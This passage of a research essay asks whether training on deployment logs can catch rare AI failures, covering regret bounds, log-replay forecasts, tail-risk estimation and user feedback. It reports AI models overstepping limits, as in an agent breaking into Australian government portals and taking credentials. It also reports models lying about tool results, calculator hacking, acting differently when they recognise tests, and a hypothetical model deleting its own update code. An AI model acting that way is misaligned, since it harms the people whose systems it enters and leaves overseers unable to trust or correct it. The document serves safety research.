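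The argument also assumes at first that the developer can compute a perfect objective, $U_t$. Nobody can do this, because the effects of a decision may take years to appear, so Christiano settles for doing as well as the aligned model in expectation. This shifts much of the difficulty onto labelling. The model no longer has to generalise far, because it is trained on each new situation as it arises, but the people or systems that score its decisions there have to generalise instead.

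A further problem for the long tail is that the guarantee concerns an average. Suppose that there is no delay ($k=1$) and that the model makes a mistake with the maximum loss $\rho$ once in every million decisions. After $T$ decisions the total loss is $\rho T/10^6$. Ignoring constant factors, that exceeds the permitted $\rho\sqrt{T}$ only when $T$ passes a trillion. A chatbot with 500 million conversations a day, counted as one decision each, would take about five and a half years to reach a trillion and would make the mistake a million times in that period. Until then, a developer could meet Christiano's target without correcting the mistake. In a low-stakes setting that is acceptable by definition, because a million mild errors hardly affect the average of a trillion conversations. But even if the bound were fully proved for neural networks, it wouldn't show that deployment corrects rare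 failures quickly.

### How many failures come before the fix

Users keep running into a failure until someone notices it and the developer releases a corrected model. With the same 500 million conversations a day, a failure in one of every million conversations happens 500 times a day. If releasing the corrected model takes five days, users run into the failure about 2,500 times. If noticing the failure takes 30 days before that, the total is about 17,500.

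The latency $k$ is then 2.5 billion decisions. Even a model that made the worst possible choice every time would have a total gap of at most $\rho T$, and Christiano's bound of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is larger than that until $T$ exceeds $k^2$, which would take 34 million years at this rate of use. The bound is therefore very schematic. For convex losses, a much better bound comes from treating the learner as $k$ copies that take turns, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next decision. This bound is $\rho\sqrt{kT}$, which falls below $\rho T$ after five days and allows an average gap of about $\rho/10$ after 500 days.

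The harm from the 2,500 failures depends on what the model gets wrong. If its cake recipe calls for ten times too much flour, each failure might waste £5 of ingredients, or £12,500 in all. Few people would want a developer to hold back a useful product for that. Suppose instead that the model gives the wrong dose of a drug, and one in a hundred people who receive the answer dies. The failure is just as rare and takes the same five days to fix, but 25 people die, and the corrected model protects only people who ask later.

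For the worst failures, even one is too many, so a faster fix doesn't help. The chance that one happens at any point during deployment matters instead. A year of this traffic is about 180 billion conversations, so keeping the chance of even one such failure below 1% over that year would require a prevalence below about 1 in 18 trillion. Confirming that with random tests would take about 55 trillion responses without a failure, by the rule of three.

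### When correction comes too late

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, made this objection in a forum debate about mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that pursue goals of their own, possibly different from those their developers intended. Someone had asked whether such models would still be a threat if developers kept updating them throughout deployment. Hubinger replied that learning online for $n$ steps amounts to training on the first $n-1$ steps and then deploying the model on the last. The main difference is that developers usually sandbox training, cutting the model off from the outside world, but don't sandbox deployment, which makes online learning more dangerous, if anything. An update after a catastrophe doesn't help, because a catastrophe is by definition unrecoverable. Another participant described how a model might behave as its training rewards until it gets a chance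 to delete the code that updates it.

Hubinger's equivalence is correct for any single decision, but it doesn't account for what the earlier steps contained. In deployment, those steps include real requests that a developer might never have thought to put in a training set. Learning from these requests helps considerably with failures that people can correct afterwards, but not with irreversible ones.

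*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the objection. Most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every behaviour and rely on every mistake being recoverable. In the paper's alternative, the payoff of each decision is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. Small gaps at each step reduce a product far more than they reduce an average. Over $T = 10{,}000$ decisions, an average gap of $1/\sqrt{T}$ is 1%. Users would hardly notice a 1% loss of quality, but with a 1% risk of catastrophe at each decision, the chance of surviving all 10,000 is about 2 in $10^{44}$.

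The learner in this model can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that ordinary online methods can learn, they give an algorithm whose regret and rate of questions both approach zero over long horizons. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), also covers a version in which irreversible damage adds up over time. In that version, total regret has to go to zero as $T$ grows, whereas Christiano's target allows it to grow without limit.

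In theory, it is better for an agent to ask before taking an irreversible action than to be corrected afterwards. For example, it could get a person's approval before deleting a database or sending a payment. This requires the person to know the right answer and the agent to recognise when to ask, and both are uncertain in a rare situation.

Christiano doesn't claim to have answered the catastrophe objection. He splits alignment roughly into "low stakes and handling catastrophes" and starts with low stakes because that part has a clear definition. He also warns that decisions can each be low-stakes and still add up to an unsafe outcome. Even if safeguards meant that any big change took thousands of days, things could deteriorate through a thousand small steps that people failed to understand. Retraining wouldn't help, because nobody would know which steps to mark as bad. A later reader who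 reviewed the post thinks existing techniques have been good enough to declare victory on low-stakes alignment. That seems premature while it's unclear whether people can spot and label such steps.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, did not expect the low-stakes assumption to be true in practice. Shah valued it as a way to set aside distribution shift temporarily, because the reward function then only has to be good enough on the examples the model trains on. At first Shah thought researchers could get an equally clean problem by assuming that the AI system is trying to maximise the true reward. Christiano objected that this has no clear meaning when several rules fit the training examples but disagree about a new one. Shah came to agree that it is better to make an assumption about the environment than about the AI system, because it is harder for a proposed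 solution to exploit it unfairly. This is a good reason to prefer the low-stakes assumption in theoretical work. Because the assumption is about the environment, a developer can also check it by looking at what a model has the power to do.

### The agents of 2026

A chatbot's answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent runs commands, sends messages and spends money, often without anyone reading each step. A single decision by an agent can therefore do far more harm. An incident in June 2026 gives some idea of both the potential harm and the latency.

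OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for unauthorised access by its models to Australian government websites. The most serious case involved a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's explanation that such tasks reflect "the kinds of detailed questions users might ask". When the model had trouble getting the figures, it got into non-public parts of the service, ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the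 model had accessed anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
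| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it was reviewing billions of past runs after a July incident in which its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the review also found activity at three other Australian agencies. At one of them, a crime statistics bureau, a model used login credentials embedded in a public map to retrieve system settings and logs. Even after OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach, it apparently took time to establish the damage. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

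The model was still in training, so the incident doesn't directly test learning from users. It is relevant because the break-in was a rare response to an ordinary request, a question about spending on skin medicines that a released agent might get on any day. The model could also reach the live internet while it trained, which weakens the usual assumption that training is a safe place to make mistakes.

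The setting was not low-stakes by Christiano's definition. One decision could lead to a break-in at a government server, and nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI had the case on record, let alone a corrected model. The actual harm seems to have been small, in large part because the portal held information that *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes as non-sensitive. If the same behaviour had exposed patient records, no later training could have made them private again. Coker also quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who considers the slow detection the main lesson. Sharma argues that if a company with OpenAI's resources can't see its own agent probing someone else's system, other organisations should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

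The possible harm from one agent has grown since June. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, which lower the chance of harm but not its possible size. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which suggests that the company no longer regards even training as low-stakes.

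The assumption can still hold for some uses of a 2026 model. An agent that edits a copy of code under version control can do little that its user can't reverse in a minute. The same agent can do permanent damage if it has the password to the live customer database. The stakes therefore depend largely on the agent's permissions, and a developer can make more decisions low-stakes by adding backups, spending limits and a delay before messages go out.

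### Staged release and rollback

A developer can also limit the harm by exposing fewer people to the model at first, or by withdrawing a faulty model before its replacement is ready. If users or reviewers notice 1% of the cases of the failure discussed earlier, which occurs in one of every million conversations, about 300 failures must occur before there is a 95% chance that someone has noticed one.

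| Release plan | Time until 300 failures | Failures after noticing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, corrected model after five days | 14 hours | 2,500 | 2,800 |
| 1% of users, corrected model after five days | 60 days | 25 | 325 |
| All users, return to the old model after one hour | 14 hours | 21 | 321 |

Staged release makes failures happen more slowly, so few more occur while the developer prepares a fix, but it still takes the same number of failures to notice the problem. A trial with 1% of users would therefore have to last two months to be a reliable check for this failure. After one week it would have produced about 35 cases, and there is a 70% chance that nobody would have noticed any of them, in which case the developer would release the model to everyone. A trial is even less informative if the early users are volunteers or employees, whose requests may not include the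 rare prompt.

Rollback does almost as well in this example without the two-month wait, because loading an old model takes much less time than training a new one. It works only if the old model doesn't have the same fault. OpenAI had such a model to return to when it withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update within days in April 2025, but a failure on a rare prompt may also be present in several earlier versions. The developer then has to block the request, switch off a feature or train faster. The company behind the coding tool Cursor has reported a five-hour training cycle, which would reduce the 2,500 failures after the developer notices the problem to about 100.

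OpenAI now uses sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after external release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company monitors most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. The Hugging Face incident had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

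OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If a public chatbot with 500 million conversations a day could stop that fast, about 200,000 more conversations would take place after the order, probably without another one-in-a-million failure. But a person or a monitor has to detect the problem first, and in the Medicare case detection took up to 54 days.

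## Do rare cases appear in user traffic?

A popular chatbot gets so many requests that even rare ones turn up often. At 500 million conversations a day, the figure used in the earlier examples, a kind of prompt that occurs in one of every ten million conversations appears about 50 times a day. Volume alone makes the first premise look almost certain to hold for anything people already ask.

Collecting data from deployed models could still fail in two ways. The conversations a developer already has are with the previous model, and the next model might go wrong in situations that never came up in them. Also, a developer can study or train on only part of the traffic, so the data can miss a rare case that occurred. The best evidence on whether old conversations cover a new model's failures is a study OpenAI published in June 2026.

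### Replaying old conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model. They delete everything after each chosen message, and a candidate model that OpenAI has not yet released writes the next reply. For example, if someone asked GPT-5.2 about loan repayments and then about paying the loan off early, the replay keeps the conversation through the second question and replaces GPT-5.2's answer to that question with one from GPT-5.4.

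An AI grader labels the new replies for each type of failure, and the share of replies with that failure is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the same grader labels a sample of its real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as a model claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March, before release. It revised them on 20 April after making the replay more realistic, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

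Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. One uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model.

The study's results show whether the logs contain the situations in which a new model fails. They don't show that training on logs removes failures, because OpenAI did not train a model on the replayed conversations.

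### How good the forecasts were

The comparison with Challenging Prompts covers nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 changes. Thirteen were changes by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so the simulation was more accurate only on the large changes.

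Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong were in extremist content. No model produced a failure of this kind on that test set, so the test set could not show a change. The simulation got all three right, though on little evidence. Its forecast of 1.3 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.1 amounts to about two replies in a sample of 200,000.

A forecast of the actual rate is harder than a forecast of its direction. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study. Some of the errors for GPT-5.4 were much larger:

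| Failure, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change across all 20 categories, but it did not. The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual number of failures. The simulation scored better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three (p = 0.66). The first analysis of the revised forecasts had given p = 0.20, but the team then found that it had entered GPT-5.2's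 rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation did better in the categories that matter, those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be.

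The simulation was closer than the rate estimates from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search, which is known as calculator hacking. Earlier models hadn't done this, so no test existed for it. Williams and colleagues later replayed GPT-5-era conversations with GPT-5.1, and their automated audit found it, which shows that old prompts can trigger a new behaviour. This is both the method's best success and its worst miss, because the audit would have caught the behaviour before release if OpenAI had run it then. It is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common, so it is weak evidence about whether an audit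 would catch a rare one.

For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three.

To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and prompts are the same as in real use, so any difference in failure rates must come from the replay environment, such as tools that respond differently. The team also used the replay environment to compare GPT-5.4's replies to prompts from the GPT-5.2 period with its replies to prompts from its own period, which isolates the effect of changes in what users ask.

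The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from the live product, and they have since fixed this.

This is good evidence for the first premise, at least for ordinary chat. Users' requests changed so little between one version of ChatGPT and the next that replaying the old requests with the new model produced failures at roughly the right rates. But the versions were only months apart, and the failures in the table are not very rare. Requests also vary from week to week. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more while one model was deployed than it did between that model and the next, although changes to OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues conclude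 that a developer should probably replay the most recent conversations available.

Models often recognise tests that people write, which gives real conversations another advantage. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of those in each group of traditional tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could therefore pass a written test but behave worse in the same situation in real use.

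Replaying an agent's work is harder, because each step depends on files and websites that have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools. When this model had aids such as a copy of the original code and records of past tool calls, a GPT-5.4 judge picked the replay as the real run 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. Without the aids, it did so 11.6% of the time. But all 120,000 runs came from OpenAI's own employees, so they may not resemble what customers ask agents to do.

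### Older, public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. WildChat's creators gathered it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues regenerated the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models.

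The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers also can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader spot dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

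Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that WildChat prompts brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real-world rate, even though people wrote those prompts at least 18 months before the model came out. Old public prompts can therefore reveal at least some of a new model's failures. However, Williams and colleagues consider WildChat substantially weaker than recent private data for predicting how common failures will be, and the difference in accuracy was too large to be chance.

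WildChat does much worse on agent-related failures. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Few resemble the long tasks with many tools that people now give to agents.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat prompts to rank models from several companies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that this may be because Petri's overall scores also depend largely on common faults such as hallucination and poorly judged refusals. This explanation is more cautious, and easier to believe, than the possibility that everyday prompts can be used to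 predict how a model would behave in rare, dangerous situations, since common failures will dominate almost any average.

### Failures too rare for the sample

Besides forecasting rates, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that GPT-5.4's real conversations would contain no new type of misalignment at a rate above about 0.003%, or one reply in 35,000. This threshold follows from the sample size and their assumption that the audit would notice any new type that occurred at least ten times. In about 700,000 conversations, a type of failure exactly at the threshold would occur 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were ten such types, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

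The audit found no new type of failure. This is reassuring only about failures that occur at or above the threshold rate, and only if the audit is as sensitive as the team assumed. At 500 million conversations a day, with one reply each, a failure just below the threshold would still happen about 14,000 times a day.

The forecasts are similarly limited, because OpenAI does not expect them to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing this failure, even though it would happen about 50 times a day in the full traffic. Such rare cases appear in user traffic, but a sample of the size OpenAI examined would probably miss them.

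A developer can detect more rare failures by searching more of the logs. Researchers estimate how common these failures are without finding many of them, either by extrapolating from a small sample or by deliberately skewing the sample.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues extrapolate. As described earlier, they use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample to forecast the highest among many more queries. They first convert each probability $p$ into a score,

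$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small values. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls in nearly a straight line at the top end:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

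Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is the point where $S = 1/n$, so

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a},$$

and the corresponding probability is $e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$.

If the riskiest query's elicitation probability is written as a power of ten, the formula implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same fraction. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 produces the behaviour once in a million tries ($10^{-6}$) and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 tries ($10^{-4}$), the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, the exponent is about −2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000 (once in 460 tries) and −1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000 (once in 60). A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure, but could still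 forecast that a deployment a hundred times larger will include a query that causes one about once in 60 tries.

In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They applied an extreme-value method to 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). The simpler method of fitting a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and the simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

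Another test used multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. The queries were instructions for different jobs, such as health assistant. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. In both tests, a model wrote the queries, and the sample came from the same distribution as the queries it was used to predict.

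The method has done worse on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic. Its forecast of the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word was too low for all 11 models they tested.

One explanation from their theory is again the long tail. The line is fitted to the kinds of prompt in the sample, so it doesn't account for a riskier kind that is too rare to have appeared there. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this by making 0.32% of the prompts much better at extracting a secret password from a model. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while the 891 prompts that stood in for deployment usually contained at least one, and the forecast was again too low. A more sophisticated formula would not help if the common prompts carry no information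 about the rare ones.

The forecasts can also be too high, as they were on average for most of the other quantities that Schwarzer and Niekum measured on WildChat, such as reply length. Even for offensive words, the forecasts for one model went from too low on average to too high as the sample grew from 1,000 to 25,000 prompts. Because the errors go in both directions, a reassuring forecast is weak evidence of safety, though an alarming one is still a good reason to investigate further.

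### Skewing the sample

Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling as a different remedy for their study's limitation. The developer divides the traffic into groups, heavily oversamples those where failures seem likely, and corrects for the oversampling afterwards.

If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, and only in conversations about drug doses, which make up one in a thousand, its rate within that group is one in 10,000. If a developer draws half of a million-conversation sample from the group, those 500,000 conversations should contain about 50 cases. An ordinary sample of a million would probably contain none. Multiplying the rate within the group by the group's share of traffic, one in a thousand, gives the overall rate of one in ten million.

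The gain depends on guessing the right group. If the failure happens in conversations about something else, the developer has only half as many chances to see it as with an ordinary sample. So the method is best for measuring rare failures that somebody already suspects.

Skewing can also help with rare responses to a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sample replies from this unsafe version, and then reweight them. With $k$ sampled replies $y_i$ to a prompt $x$, their estimate of the original model's chance of a harmful reply is

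$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the reply under the original model, $q$ its probability under the unsafe version, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the unsafe version gives harmful replies one time in five, and that each of these is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. Then 500 samples contain about 100 harmful replies, each with a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimate is one in 10,000. Direct sampling would need tens of thousands of replies to find a handful of cases. In experiments the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

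Such estimates could replace the rough proxies for elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues mostly used, such as the probability of one exact sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests the same use for its own method of estimating individual rare probabilities.

Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly affect how often a model gives a harmful reply. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes drew a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B about once in eight million tries. The most dangerous rewording, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", drew one 28% of the time. This is a problem for the first premise, because a log may contain a request many times without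 containing the wording that makes the model fail.

The method needs the model's weights, which most outsiders don't have, and it relies on an AI judge to recognise harm. Angell and colleagues used small sets of test prompts, and say that making an estimate for realistic, harmless requests would be a valuable next step.

### Who is missing from the logs

A larger or better-chosen sample helps only with cases that are in the logs. Many conversations never enter the data that a developer may train on. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which the company updated in March 2026, explains that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. The defaults differ between products:

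| Product | OpenAI's default |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | May train on conversations unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | No training unless the organisation chooses to share data |
| API, through which developers build their own products | No training unless the customer opts in |

According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*, opting out of training applies only to new conversations. Anthropic has had a similar opt-out rule for consumers since September 2025. OpenAI's API customers can share data in ways such as giving feedback in the Playground, the web page from which OpenAI drew InstructGPT's prompts.

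The deployment simulation study left out even more conversations. Besides those of users who had opted out, it excluded temporary chats, Enterprise and API traffic, employees' ChatGPT conversations and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. Its main results therefore don't cover cases such as a user uploading a contract and asking what it requires them to do.

Unlike the missing mass discussed earlier, these gaps do not shrink as a sample grows. If nearly all requests to reconcile two hospitals' medication lists come through hospitals' business accounts, a billion consumer conversations may include hardly any. The gap can be serious even when the excluded traffic looks much like the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, once the deployment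 is large enough. In their password experiment, drawing the sample only from the mildest type of attack raised the squared forecast error from about 3 to 14.

People who opt out of training may also differ from those who don't. If people with an illness or a lawsuit to discuss are more likely to opt out, the logs will underrepresent the conversations in which a bad answer does the most harm. To measure how the topics differ, a developer would have to analyse conversations that users asked it not to train on, which its privacy rules may not allow.

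People who don't use the product leave no logs, and a model's failures can keep them away. Someone who asks for a notice in Faroese, gets a poor one and never comes back contributes one example, while fluent English speakers get good answers and contribute thousands. In an extreme form of this problem, users of the original GPT-3 submitted few instructions.

Gaps are hardest to fill when a model gains a new ability. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are no evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. If old conversations don't call on a new ability, replaying them won't reveal its failures, and stratified sampling will have no relevant conversations to select. Few people, for instance, will ask a chatbot that can't make payments to settle whichever invoices are due. As with InstructGPT, somebody has to write the first prompts by hand,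 because real ones accumulate only after release, when the model is already making payments.

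## Can rare failures be found in the logs?

Developers can learn from a failure in the logs only after someone finds it. A person who read one conversation a minute, day and night, would find a one-in-a-million failure about once every two years. Developers therefore need signals that point to the conversations worth reading. Some signals come from users, who rate answers, complain, send annoyed follow-ups or give up. Others come from AI graders that read the conversations.

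### What users reveal

Ratings are the most direct signal, but few people give them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on only 0.6% of turns, and only 2% of conversations contained a rating. Ratings were more common in 2022 on Meta's research chatbot, BlenderBot 3. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of users gave at least one rating and 19% of conversations contained one, though these figures cover only people who agreed to release their data. People trying out a research chatbot may also be more willing to rate answers than people at work.

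If users rate 2% of conversations, a failure that happens 500 times a day will appear in about ten of the ten million conversations rated that day. People who run into the failure may rate more often than average, but only if they notice it.

Little is publicly known about who the raters are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude. They warn that people who choose to give ratings may rate problematic conversations disproportionately often. Signs that these users were vulnerable, for example in a personal crisis, became more common during 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether users had become more open about their troubles or different people had started rating.

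Follow-up messages provide feedback more often than ratings do. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the mood of each message that followed an answer. About 8% of turns were positive or negative, more than 13 times the share with ratings, and most of those were negative. The model's labels matched human ones 75% of the time overall and 85% for negative messages. In WildChat, *WildFeedback* (2024) found satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of conversations with more than one exchange. But if a user leaves without replying, the log doesn't show whether they were satisfied or fed up.

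Complaints contain more detail, but those about a rare fault can be hard to pick out from the rest. On 5 August 2025, a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating only in late August, about three weeks after the bug appeared, although the bug was 8,000 times as common as a one-in-a-million failure. Its evaluations had missed the problem, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Reports were similarly hard to act on in spring 2026, when the coding agent Claude Code had three faults that Anthropic's staff and evaluations did not reproduce at first. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* credits users who sent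 in specific, reproducible examples with finally locating them. All of these faults were in the surrounding software or settings rather than in behaviours the model had learned, but users report both kinds in the same way.

Many failures draw no reaction from the user. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It marked 63% as failures, including plausible answers to a slightly different question from the one the user meant. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, 12% were visible, and the rest were mixed. But 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, so those users had no chance to react. The invisible share was 50% among longer conversations, which is a fairer estimate. Visible failures were most over-represented in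 software development, where users can run the code and see it fail.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%. The vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this means little because no user was there to react to the new answers.

### OpenAI's search for worsening moods

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search that starts from users' reactions but doesn't require them to complain. OpenAI runs reasoning models, which it calls AI judges, over past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow this. A judge looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assesses whether something the assistant did might have caused the change and writes a diagnosis supported by quotations. AI models then cluster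 the diagnoses to find recurring themes. OpenAI doesn't give the judges a list of failures to look for, and it uses mood only to direct the search, not as a training target.

In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, in words that could have meant either certain cells or entire rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The user ran it, lost the data and came back annoyed. A reviewer who saw only the request and the code might well have approved the code, because only the user's reaction showed which meaning was intended.

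In another case, a user asked the assistant to polish messages begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The assistant complied, though it had earlier advised against asking for money. The user had no complaint. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the judge picked out the conversation because it classified the pleas in the messages as signs of the user's own distress, and only then identified the possible scam.

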